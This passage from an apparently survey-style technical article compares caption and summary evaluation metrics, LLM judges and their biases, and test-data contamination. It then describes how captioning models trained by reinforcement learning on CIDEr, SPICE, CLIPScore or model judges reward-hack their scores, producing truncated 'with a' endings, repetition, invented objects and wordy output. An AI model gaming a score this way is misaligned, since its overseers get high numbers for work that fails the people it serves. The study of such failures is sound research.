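Because the score is an average over tokens, one wrong name still lowers it very little. If the wrong name has a similarity of 0.7 to the right one, recall for a 55-word reference falls by 0.3/55, or about half a point out of 100, compared with 1.8 points for ROUGE-1.

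BERTScore's ranking of SummEval's systems was much closer to the human ranking than ROUGE-1's was, but BERTScore does less well on single captions. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) found a tau of 0.39 between BERTScore and the expert ratings of Flickr8K, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr. On Composite, BERTScore was slightly behind even ROUGE-L.

### CLIPScore: comparing a caption with its image

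CLIPScore needs no references. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for a text. Training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushed those of mismatched ones apart. For an image vector v and a caption vector c:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 only to make the scores easier to read, since the cosines mostly lie between 0 and 0.4. RefCLIPScore, a version that also uses references, is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the candidate's cosine with its closest reference.

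CLIPScore can reward a correct detail that every reference left out, but it is less useful for choosing between two good captions. In PASCAL-50S, when one of two human captions belonged to a different image, CLIPScore scored the correct one higher 99% of the time. When both were correct, its ranking matched human judgements on 56.5% of pairs, compared with 65.1% for CIDEr. That comparison favours CIDEr because the raters never saw the images.

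Hessel and colleagues also report 68.3% for SPICE on pairs of machine captions, with ties broken at random. If that is right, tied scores can't fully explain why SPICE reached only 49.5% in the 2025 survey.

News captions are another weak point because they often depend on names and events that a picture doesn't show. Metrics that use references correlated best with human judgements of these captions.

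### Regression on human ratings

CLIP learned to match captions with images, but not to predict which of two matching captions people prefer. Polos, DENEB and Pearl learn these preferences from human ratings, much as a reward model does. According to *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, a survey by Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), Polos learned from the ratings in the Polaris dataset. Nebula, a dataset built later for DENEB, has about three times as many images as Polaris. DENEB is also designed to avoid overrating captions with invented content.

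Pearl is the newest of the three. In *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025) trained it on Spica, a collection of 333,397 ratings from 2,360 people. Several existing networks, including CLIP, turn the image, the candidate and each reference into vectors. Pearl then compares the candidate's vectors with the others, using operations that start as subtraction and multiplication and change during training. Further layers convert the result into a predicted rating. The final score is the average of the image-based score and the highest reference-based score, or the image-based score alone if there are no references.

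For learned metrics, a better image–text network seems to matter more than a complicated regression, which may be largely unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues, the 2026 team that split tau into detection and ranking, fitted a ridge regression, a simple linear model, to the output of a newer image–text network. It matched or beat Polos, DENEB and Pearl on the three most recent test sets. When they gave the same linear model the CLIP features that Polos uses, they found no significant difference from Polos on those sets.

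### How a judge's rating becomes a score

A language model used as a judge follows written instructions instead of a formula. In *G-Eval* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 rated summaries by working through evaluation steps and then filling in a form. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, well above that of any earlier method.

If a judge simply prints a digit, many texts get the same score. Most caption judges therefore use the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible digits. Zhang and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 9 and calculated:

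score = 1/9 × Σ(d × p_d) / Σp_d

Here p_d is the probability that the next token is the digit d. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 to the digits 6, 7 and 8, and the remaining 0.1 to tokens that aren't digits. The average digit is 6.3/0.9 = 7.0, so the score is 0.78. If another caption gets 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 for the same digits, the average is 7.2 and the score is 0.80. The model would most likely print "7" for both, but the second caption still gets the higher score.

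FLEUR applies this idea to LLaVA, an open vision-language model, without training it on ratings. In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA on ratings and more than 42,000 explanations written by GPT-4o. EXPERT produces a score to two decimal places, then explains it in terms of fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. People rated these explanations well above FLEUR's. But the model writes the explanation after the score, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the model reached the score that way.

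A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, and Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGEL* that the irrelevant ones add noise to a rating from 1 to 5. They replaced the model's output layer with a small network that has five outputs. They first trained this network to imitate the original model's ratings, then froze it and trained the rest of the model on human ratings.

The Rigel paper's own tests suggest that training on human ratings matters more than the new output layer. Without reference captions, Rigel has a tau of 0.599 with the Flickr8K experts' ratings. A version trained on the same human ratings but with the ordinary output layer reached 0.594. With the new layer but no training on human ratings, tau was only 0.226, worse than ROUGE.

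### How much closer to people on captions

The table gives Kendall's tau with human ratings, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on FOIL. FOIL tests whether a metric scores a correct caption higher than a copy with one noun swapped for a wrong one. Metrics that use references had one reference caption per image in that test.

| Metric | Compares the caption with | Flickr8K, experts | Composite | Swapped noun |
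|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | references | 0.323 | 0.324 | 71.7% |
| CIDEr | references | 0.439 | 0.377 | 82.5% |
| SPICE | references | 0.449 | 0.403 | 75.5% |
| BERTScore | references | 0.392 | 0.301 | 88.6% |
| CLIPScore | image | 0.512 | 0.538 | 87.2% |
| Polos | both | 0.564 | 0.576 | 93.3% |
| DENEB | both | 0.565 | 0.579 | 95.1% |
| Pearl | both | 0.586 | 0.604 | 96.5% |
| FLEUR | image | 0.530 | 0.635 | 96.8% |
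| EXPERT | image | 0.567 | 0.650 | |
| Rigel | image | 0.599 | 0.643 | 98.7% |
| Rigel | both | 0.590 | 0.661 | 99.1% |

The biggest improvement on Composite comes from using the image. CLIPScore is 0.16 ahead of CIDEr, and Rigel with references is another 0.12 ahead. The differences among the newest metrics are much smaller. Gains on Flickr8K matter less because that dataset mostly tests whether a metric rejects captions that belong to a different picture.

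Some of these figures have been copied from paper to paper, and errors can be copied with them. Koyama and colleagues list BERTScore at 0.467 on Flickr8K, but Hessel and colleagues measured 0.392 and give 0.467 as the result for a modified version called BERT-S++. The later table therefore probably lists the BERT-S++ result under BERTScore.

Zhang and colleagues ranked 33 metrics under the same conditions. Three open models that had never been trained on caption ratings came first on Polaris and Spica, and Rigel came first on Flickr8K and Composite. The three models received the reference captions as well as the image. For acceptable captions, their scores agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than other people's ratings did.

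### Judges of summaries vary by quality and language

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on summaries of 150 documents in English and Chinese, from six domains including news, medical papers and meetings. Three annotators checked each summary sentence for factual errors (faithfulness) and which of the document's key facts the summary contained (completeness and conciseness). Each cell gives the judge's Pearson correlation with human judgements, first for English and then for Chinese.

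| Judge | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

None of the four models was the best judge in every case. Qwen was the best at judging faithfulness in both languages but the worst at judging completeness in English. All four judged faithfulness less well in Chinese than in English. Their agreement with human judgements also varied between domains, most of all for Llama in Chinese. Validating a judge on the completeness of English news summaries therefore gives little evidence of how well it detects errors in Chinese medical summaries.

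These correlations may overstate how well the judges match human ratings. One of the eight summarisers, mT5, averaged 12% for faithfulness in English, while the others averaged 78% to 89%, and such an outlier can raise Pearson's r considerably. The annotators also saw arguments for and against each sentence, and a provisional verdict, all written by Llama. This could have biased their labels towards those a language model would give, although Llama itself was the worst judge of faithfulness. The judges are 2024 models, so newer ones may do better. The study's main results don't include ROUGE, so they don't measure the judges' improvement over it.

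A language model's ratings also depend on its instructions. In *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025) looked for measurable features of a text that track human ratings of relevance and coherence. Telling GPT models to use those features brought their ratings closer to people's.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that model judges might prefer text written by language models. This bias would be serious in an evaluation where the judge, or a closely related model, is also being evaluated. Hirano and colleagues give the bias as a main reason for building Pearl without a large language model, though they cite earlier evidence for it rather than testing it on captions.

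Min and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own summaries by comparing each judge's scores for its own summaries with the average scores the other judges gave them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the others did, but Llama 3.1 rated its own lower, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. One weakness of this comparison is that a judge that gives high scores to every summary would appear to favour its own.

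Using a judge model from a different company than the systems being tested is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough if the judge favours machine-written text in general.

### Fluent captions with one wrong fact

A metric can have high accuracy on swapped nouns and still give false captions high scores. The test pairs two nearly identical captions, and the metric only has to score the true one slightly higher. In ordinary use it scores a single caption, and the correct parts of a false caption can keep its score high.

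Zhang and colleagues show a caption from Polaris that mentions two women where the picture has a woman and a man. CLIP-type metrics and metrics trained on ratings placed it near the top, while a model judge gave it a low score, as people did. Similarly, Pearl gave 0.21 to "the elephant is brown", a caption that misidentifies the subject of the picture and that people scored 0. Hirano and colleagues suspect that the correct colour raised Pearl's score.

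Model judges make different mistakes. The human score for the unfinished caption "A baby laying on a bed with a blue" was 0.20, while EXPERT gave it 0.43 and FLEUR 0.59. FLEUR's explanation treated the caption as describing a blue bed. EXPERT's explanation correctly described the sentence as incomplete, but its score was still more than double the human one. Kim and colleagues examined EXPERT's 100 largest errors and found that the most common was too low a score for a caption that lacked detail.

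### Short-caption metrics on long captions

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so CLIPScore can't account for the end of a long description. CLIP also responds weakly to single details. In a test reported in *SPECS* (2025), adding a correct detail to a caption raised its similarity to the image only 63% of the time, and adding a wrong one lowered it 68% of the time.

SPECS is a version of CLIPScore for long captions. Its developers started from a CLIP model that reads 248 tokens and divided captions into small units such as "a blanket with fringed edges". They trained the model to raise its score when a caption gained a correct unit and to lower it when the added unit came from another image. The success rate rose to 95% for correct units and 90% for units from other images. The second figure probably overstates how well the model spots real errors, because a detail from a random image is usually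 easy to recognise as wrong.

The next table compares metrics on 100 images, each with five long captions that people had rated.

| Metric | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.06 |
| CLIPScore | 0.17 |
| ROUGE | 0.19 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.27 |
| SPECS | 0.41 |
| FLEUR | 0.42 |
| DCScore (uses GPT-4o) | 0.53 |

CLIPScore tracks human judgements of short captions much better than ROUGE and BLEU-4 do, but it does worse than both on long captions. SPECS does about as well as FLEUR while needing less than 1/250 of the computation.

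But SPECS loses much of CLIPScore's ability to match captions to images. Before the special training, the model picked the right long caption for an image 76% of the time. Afterwards it did so only 0.3% of the time, because some captions had become similar to almost every image. A high SPECS score is therefore poor evidence that a caption belongs to the picture. The developers couldn't train one model that worked well at all lengths, so they recommend CLIP for captions under 60 tokens and SPECS for longer ones.

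### Test captions in the training data

A metric trained on human ratings can do well on a test because it has already been trained on the test items. The developers of Polaris, Nebula and Spica used some of the same images and ratings, so Zhang and colleagues checked for overlap by matching images by their pixels and captions by their exact text.

Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the ratings in the Polaris test set, and Nebula's contained half. These were copies rather than new ratings of the same captions. Of the captions shared between Spica's training set and the Polaris test set, 96.7% had the same average rating in both.

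To measure the effect, the researchers trained Pearl with and without the captions that also appeared in test sets. Its tau on the Polaris test set was 0.613 with them and 0.576 without. Having less training data explains only about 0.01 of that drop. Several checks point to memorisation as the cause of the rest:

- The duplicates raised tau by 0.064 on the test captions that Pearl had seen, but by only 0.012 on captions of unseen images.
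- Removing the same number of similar captions, but keeping the duplicates, left Pearl's advantage on the duplicated captions intact.
- On the duplicated captions, the gap between the two versions grew from 0.025 to 0.104 as training continued. On the rest it hardly changed.

The difference was enough to change the winner. With the duplicates, Pearl would have come first on Polaris, but without them it came twelfth.

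DENEB gained less than 0.01 from its duplicates. One likely reason is that Nebula stores each caption once with its average rating, whereas Spica repeats a duplicated caption once per rating, or 6.4 times on average. Finding duplicates is therefore not enough to show that a score is inflated.

Pearl's published results are not affected, because its developers did not report a score on the Polaris test set. EXPERT's results might be, because its training files contain half of the Polaris test ratings and a quarter of Nebula's, and Kim and colleagues report results on both. Nobody has retrained EXPERT without those ratings, so the size of any effect is unknown. The audit found no sign of inflation in Rigel's results, but its method could not rule out inflation of a few hundredths.

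### Cost, repeatability and openness

Hirano and colleagues timed several metrics on the combined test sets of three captioning benchmarks:

| Metric | Time |
|---|---|
| ROUGE, CIDEr, CLIPScore | under 36 seconds |
| Pearl | 2.6 minutes |
| SPICE | 5.3 minutes |
| FLEUR | 3.7 hours |
| CLAIR (uses GPT-3.5) | 8.3 hours |
| G-VEval (uses GPT-4o) | 11 hours |

A few hours is acceptable for a final comparison of systems, but too long for scoring every saved version of a model during training. Metrics like Pearl are fast enough for that, and Pearl is faster than SPICE.

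Scores are harder to reproduce when the judge runs on a company's servers. The company can update or withdraw the model, and then nobody can reproduce an old score or score a new system in the same way. Outsiders also can't check whether the test captions were in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues left such judges out of their ranking for these reasons, and because the services reveal only some of the token probabilities. The ROUGE and CIDEr formulas don't change, but faulty packages and unreported settings have often made their scores hard to reproduce too.

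An open model avoids most of these problems if the evaluator records its exact version, the prompt and how the score was calculated. Using an open model need not reduce accuracy much. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o had a tau of 0.543 on the Flickr8K experts' ratings and 0.659 on Composite, while EXPERT, built on an open model with 13 billion parameters, had 0.567 and 0.650.

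## What captioners produce when trained to raise a score

Since about 2016, many researchers have trained captioning models to raise the same scores they use to evaluate the models, most often CIDEr. In some studies this training improved the captions. But it also produced captions that stop mid-sentence, repeat themselves or mention objects that aren't in the picture.

### Self-critical sequence training

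A captioning model writes one word at a time, assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary based on the image and the words so far. Ordinary training gives the model the first few words of a human caption and raises the probability of the word that comes next. The earlier words always come from a person, so the model is never exposed to its own mistakes. This training also doesn't use the evaluation metric. CIDEr can't simply replace the usual training objective, because its score changes in jumps when a word changes, and the usual method needs a smooth function.

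Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, avoided this problem with reinforcement learning. They start with a model that has already learned from human captions, and repeat four steps:

1. The model samples a caption for a training image, picking each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. The model writes a second caption "greedily", always picking the most probable word.
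3. The metric scores both captions against the references.
4. If the sampled caption scored higher than the greedy one, the training procedure makes it more probable. If it scored lower, the procedure makes it less probable.

With s for the sampled caption, g for the greedy one, r for the score and p for the model's probability, each update moves the model's parameters in the direction:

(r(s) − r(g)) × ∇ log p(s)

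Suppose the greedy caption has a CIDEr score of 110, and two samples score 130 and 95. (CIDEr scores in this section are multiplied by 100, as is usual.) Subtracting the greedy score gives the first sample a weight of +20 and the second −15. Without the subtraction, both samples would become more probable, and training would need many more samples to favour the better one. The subtraction makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

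The next table gives results for one of the models that Rennie and colleagues trained on different metrics.

| Training target | CIDEr | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 90.9 | 52.3 | 28.6 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 25.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 55.4 | 31.6 | 24.5 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 24.6 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 51.3 | 25.3 | 25.9 |

Each metric was highest when captioners were trained to raise it. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores, while training on CIDEr raised all four, so Rennie and colleagues concentrated on CIDEr. On the COCO evaluation server, a combination of four of their models reached a CIDEr score of 114.7, nearly ten points above the previous best of 104.9. Because these metrics share many errors, the rise in all four is weaker evidence of better captions than it seems.

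### Captions that end in "with a"

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIDEr and found that 46.44% of its captions ended in fragments such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1, and "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" scored 146.5. They submitted a second model's captions to the COCO server, and 72.7% of those had such endings.

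They also deleted the fragments and rescored the captions to measure how much the fragments had added. In the table, "attention" lets a model focus on different parts of the image for different words.

| Model | Human captions only | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on CIDEr, fragments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |

Nearly half of the gain from CIDEr training came from the broken endings, which accounted for 5.7 of 12.0 points for the first model and 4.9 of 10.6 for the second.

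*Meta Learning for Image Captioning* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2019) attributes the endings to two features of CIDEr-D. The metric lowers the score of a caption that is shorter than the references, and it gives common phrases very little weight. A model can therefore lengthen a short caption with common words and lose almost no score for adding them.

Another of Guo and colleagues' examples, "a person holding a cell phone in a", shows how this works. It has six words without the fragment "in a" and eight with it. Against a ten-word reference, the fragment reduces the difference in length from four words to two, so the length penalty multiplies the similarity by 0.95 instead of 0.80. Suppose the single-word weights are 1 for "person" and "holding", 2 for "cell" and "phone", 0.4 for "in" and 0 for "a". Suppose also that the reference doesn't contain "in" and the similarity is 0.60 before adding the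 fragment or applying the penalty.

| | Without "in a" | With "in a" |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the caption's vector | √10 = 3.16 | √10.16 = 3.19 |
| Similarity before the penalty | 0.600 | 0.595 |
| Length penalty | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Single-word score | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The fragment raises the single-word score by 17%, although neither of its words matches anything new in the reference. If the caption continued with a wrong noun of weight 2, the gain would shrink to less than 4%. When the next noun is likely to be wrong, the captioner does better on this score by stopping just before it.

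The fragment can lower the score for longer n-grams. It adds two four-word sequences, "a cell phone in" and "cell phone in a", to the caption's original three. If all five have equal weight and neither new one is in the reference, the four-word similarity falls by about 8%, even with the smaller length penalty. Adding a fragment therefore doesn't always raise the score, which may be why models add one to only about half of their captions.

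Li, Chen and Liu call this behaviour reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning for getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In one of their examples, "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a" scored 180, while a person's caption, "a modern looking bathroom has a toilet and a sink", scored 105. These fragments score highly partly because of the length penalty, one of CIDEr-D's safeguards against gaming.

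### What the end marker does

Captioning models end each caption with a special marker. If the scoring code counts this marker as a word during training, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" no longer raise the score. Rennie and colleagues had already found that these fragments dominated the gains in score when the marker was left out, and that including it solved the problem completely.

Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to the marker having more weight than words like "with". But CIDEr's formula gives zero weight to a marker that occurs in every reference. The longer n-grams that include the marker explain the effect better. Hardly any reference ends in "in a", so "in a" followed by the marker has a high weight and no match. A proper ending such as "cell phone" followed by the marker may well match a reference.

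Counting the marker lowers the reported score. Hu and colleagues trained the same model four times with each setting, and the average CIDEr score on the test set was 128.9 with the marker and 130.9 without it. Without the marker, about half of the captions ended in a fragment, and 89.8% of those ended in "a". When the researchers deleted the fragments, the average fell to 127.3, slightly below the average with the marker.

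The leading systems of 2019 and 2020 scored 129.6 and 131.4, so a difference of two points matters. Hu and colleagues retrained several published systems, including AoANet, whose score rose by 3.4 points on the test set and 4.1 on the validation set when the marker was left out. They also checked 25 captioning systems from 2018 to 2022. Twelve counted the marker, eight did not, and the code for the other five was unavailable. A reader comparing CIDEr scores from those years needs to know which setting each paper used, and a few example captions may not reveal it, since half of them look normal.

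Guo and colleagues instead eliminated the broken endings by restricting the model's choice of words during training. The model could choose a word only if it completed a run of three or four words that occurred at least five times in the human captions, which reduced the choice from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average. The attention model that used runs of four words had a CIDEr score of 102.0, below the 105.7 of the model with broken endings, but in 1,000 comparisons by volunteers its captions won 400 times, lost 251 times and tied 349 times. A variant that used a small language model to rule out unlikely words also avoided broken endings and scored 105.9, so a model can write complete sentences without losing CIDEr points.

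### SPICE alone, and the combination with CIDEr

In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a captioning model to raise its SPICE score because SPICE had agreed best with human judgements of whole systems. The model produced long, ungrammatical captions full of repeated phrases. Its caption for a photograph of a fire engine included "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus".

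SPICE doesn't penalise repetition or bad grammar, and a longer caption has more chances to mention something in the references. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good metric has to meet two conditions: captions that people consider good should score high, and captions that score high should be good. They argue that SPICE meets only the first. A correlation computed on ordinary captions mostly tests the first condition, because such captions rarely include the strange ones a model learns to produce in training.

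Their solution was SPIDEr, which gives equal weight to SPICE and CIDEr. Repeated phrases lower the CIDEr part, and the model trained on SPIDEr wrote "a red fire truck is on a city street" for the same photograph. When Li, Chen and Liu added SPICE to a CIDEr reward, SPICE rose from 21.0 to 21.3 and CIDEr fell only slightly, from 120.9 to 120.4.

Liu and colleagues' human evaluation is among the best evidence that training on a metric can help readers. Three raters judged each caption for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority decided the rating. For the model trained only on human captions, 38% of the captions were rated better than "bad". The models trained on SPIDEr (p < 0.001) and on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE (p = 0.003) did significantly better. The SPIDEr model was four percentage points ahead of the weighted-sum model (p = 0.014), although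 it scored lower on those four metrics.

The raters gave 87% of human captions a rating better than "bad", so all the models were still far behind.

### Less variety

Training on CIDEr also makes captions more alike. In *Describing like Humans*, Wang and Chan (2019) had captioning models write ten captions for each of 5,000 images. When a model trained on human captions sampled its words at random, the ten captions were nearly always completely different. After training on CIDEr, they were almost always the same, and the model's vocabulary was much smaller.

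To measure variety, Wang and Chan compute the CIDEr similarity between every pair of the m captions for an image and arrange the results in a matrix. From the matrix's eigenvalues λ, with λ₁ the largest, they calculate:

r = √λ₁ / Σ√λᵢ

diversity = −log_m(r)

If all ten captions are identical, only one eigenvalue is above zero, so r is 1 and diversity is 0. If they have nothing in common, all the eigenvalues are equal, so r is 1/10 and diversity is 1. This measure correlated at 0.62 with people's ratings of how varied the captions were.

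Captions become less varied because of the training target. Training on human captions spreads probability over the different things people write, while training on CIDEr concentrates it on the wording with the highest expected score, which is usually the most typical one. Someone who reads only one caption per image won't notice that the model's other captions for that image are the same, but may notice that the caption is generic.

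The model trained only on human captions produced very varied captions, but they were often inaccurate or not fluent. Wang and Chan got closer to human captions on both accuracy and variety by training on the two targets at once. Guo and colleagues' restriction on word choice also helped. With it, 78% of captions didn't occur in the training data, compared with 59% for ordinary CIDEr training.

### Invented objects

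A complete, fluent caption can still be false. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. Another produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The false caption scored higher on both CIDEr (87 against 54) and SPICE (0.22 against 0.13).

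To measure such errors, they introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It looks for 80 kinds of object in the caption, using a list of synonyms, and compares them with the objects that annotators marked in the image or mentioned in the reference captions. There are two versions:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with an invented object / all captions

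The caption with the bench mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), one of which is invented, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. The next table gives the CIDEr score and CHAIRs of five models before and after self-critical training on CIDEr.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIRs before | CHAIRs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
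| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but three of them more often mentioned objects that were not in the image. TopDown had the largest gain in CIDEr and the largest increase in captions with this error. SPICE also rose for all three models that made the error more often, so reporting it alongside CIDEr would not have revealed the problem.

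Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. Training on it may favour objects that are common in similar pictures, since they will often match a reference. But how the model chooses words when captioning also matters. The figures in the table come from beam search, which keeps several partial captions and continues the most probable ones. When Att2In chose its words greedily after CIDEr training, its rate was 10.8%, the same as its beam-search rate before that training. CIDEr training therefore can't explain the whole increase, at least for this model.

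Researchers still use CHAIR; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to detailed descriptions by vision-language models. CHAIR misses wrong colours, actions and relations, and any object outside its 80 kinds. A model can also lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, so the score is most informative alongside a measure of how much of the picture the captions cover.

### Training on CLIPScore

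*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) used CLIPScore as the score in self-critical training because CLIPScore can reward details that the references leave out. The last column of the table gives the share of captions for which a CLIP model ranked the image being described first among the test images.

| Training target | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
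| Human captions only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

Training on CLIPScore alone produced captions that mention many details and then become incoherent. One caption about parked aeroplanes ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP was not trained to distinguish good sentences from bad ones, so lists of relevant words can score very high. When CLIP was used to search for images by caption, it found the right image more often with these captions than with human ones, which had a success rate of 29.5%. That result is weak evidence of quality for readers, because CLIP was used for both the training score and the search.

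Cho and colleagues then trained CLIP's text network to recognise bad grammar. They made bad examples by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human captions, and added a small network that estimates the probability g that a caption is grammatical. The new reward was 2 × CLIPScore + g. This removed the repetition and kept much of the extra detail. The caption about the aeroplanes became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which includes the wet ground that the model trained on CIDEr had left out.

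People compared these captions with those of two other models on 50 images. They preferred the new captions to the CIDEr-trained model's in 51.0% of judgements, and preferred the CIDEr-trained model's in 30.8%. They also preferred the new captions to those of the model trained only on human captions, but by a smaller margin, 49.0% to 41.8%. CIDEr training therefore doesn't seem to have helped readers here, whereas metric training did in Liu and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that the 50 images didn't come from COCO, the collection used for training, so what the model learned from COCO may not have worked as well on them.

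People preferred the captions that scored lower on CIDEr, which is reference-based. They scored 71.0, 54 points below the CIDEr-trained model's captions. Part of that gap must come from correct details that the references don't mention.

### Two later attempts with CLIP

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, replaced self-critical training with a method they call DiCO. The captioner writes five captions for an image, and a CLIP-based metric picks the best one as the winner. With w for the winner, lᵢ for the four losers, p for the model's probability and p₀ for the probability before this training, the method minimises:

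loss = −log σ(β × log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β × Σ γᵢ × log(p(lᵢ)/p₀(lᵢ)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights γᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for losers that scored further below the winner. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the losers, compared with the original model. Once the winner has a large lead, increasing it hardly changes the loss, so there is little pressure to move further from the original model. Self-critical training has no such limit. It makes any sampled caption that beats the greedy one more probable, however strange the caption is.

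The next table compares the two methods on the same captioner. PAC-S is another metric based on CLIP.

| Target | Method | CIDEr | METEOR | CLIPScore | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | self-critical | 1.1 | 23.0 | 0.865 | 0.834 |
| CLIPScore | DiCO | 82.6 | 27.1 | 0.837 | 0.856 |
| PAC-S | self-critical | 51.1 | 28.4 | 0.805 | 0.862 |
| PAC-S | DiCO | 89.1 | 28.4 | 0.812 | 0.877 |

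When CLIPScore was the target, self-critical training reached a higher CLIPScore than DiCO but did worse on the other three metrics. Its CIDEr score of 1.1 probably exaggerates how bad its captions were, because CIDEr-D gives almost no credit to captions that are much too long, and METEOR fell far less. When PAC-S was the target, DiCO scored at least as high as self-critical training on all four metrics, including PAC-S. Moratelli and colleagues report that a human evaluation also supported their method.

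Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *L-CLIPScore*, built a smaller and faster version of CLIPScore and used it for self-critical training. As in earlier cases, the trained model repeated words for visible things and wrote ungrammatical captions. It scored 82.3 on L-CLIPScore, compared with 76.3 for a model trained on CIDEr, but only 47.2 on CIDEr, compared with 114.5 for the other model.

Adding CIDEr to the reward prevented the collapse, as adding it to a SPICE reward had nine years earlier. With equal weights for CIDEr and a version of L-CLIPScore that also uses references, CIDEr rose to 118.7 and L-CLIPScore was 77.7. In a separate test with the image-only version, every mixture with 30% to 70% CIDEr scored between 115 and 117 on CIDEr, so the exact proportions hardly mattered. It is less certain that the mixture improves on CIDEr alone. Hu and colleagues reached 128.9 by training a similar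 model on CIDEr, so the model that scored 114.5 may not have been a strong comparison.

### Rewards from model judges and from questions

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that captioners also learn to exploit model judges and reward models, even though model judges agree with people better than CLIPScore does and can recognise bad grammar. Captions become wordy when the judge favours long answers and too brief when it favours short ones. The training was also unstable.

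Xing and colleagues therefore reward a caption for being useful. A large vision-language model first writes multiple-choice questions about each training image. The researchers keep only the questions that a smaller model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, so that general knowledge isn't enough. A language model that can't access the image then answers the questions from the caption alone. The reward is the share it gets right:

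reward = correct answers / questions asked

If the caption mentions a red frisbee, the language model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. The order of the options changes each time in case the model favours one position. The training method resembles the self-critical one, but it compares each caption with the average of a group of captions for the same image instead of with a greedy caption. It also penalises moving too far from the original model. Cho and colleagues cite a 2020 paper that had already rewarded captions for the questions they help to answer.

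A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote captions about as useful as those of a 72-billion-parameter model, and scored 8.4% higher on average than it had before the training. However, that test also had a language model answer questions from captions, so it measured nearly the same thing as the reward. Better evidence comes from vision-language models trained on a million of these captions, which did better on most of 12 benchmarks than models trained on equally large sets of other captions. This shows that the captions are useful for training models, but not that people prefer to read them.

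The question-based reward penalizes false details and repetition only when they lead to a wrong answer. It also encourages length, because a longer caption can answer more questions. *CapRL++* (2026), which extends the method to video, adds a length-dependent term to reduce redundancy. The need for this term suggests that counting correct answers is not enough to keep captions concise.

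## What summarisers produce when trained on ROUGE or on a reward model

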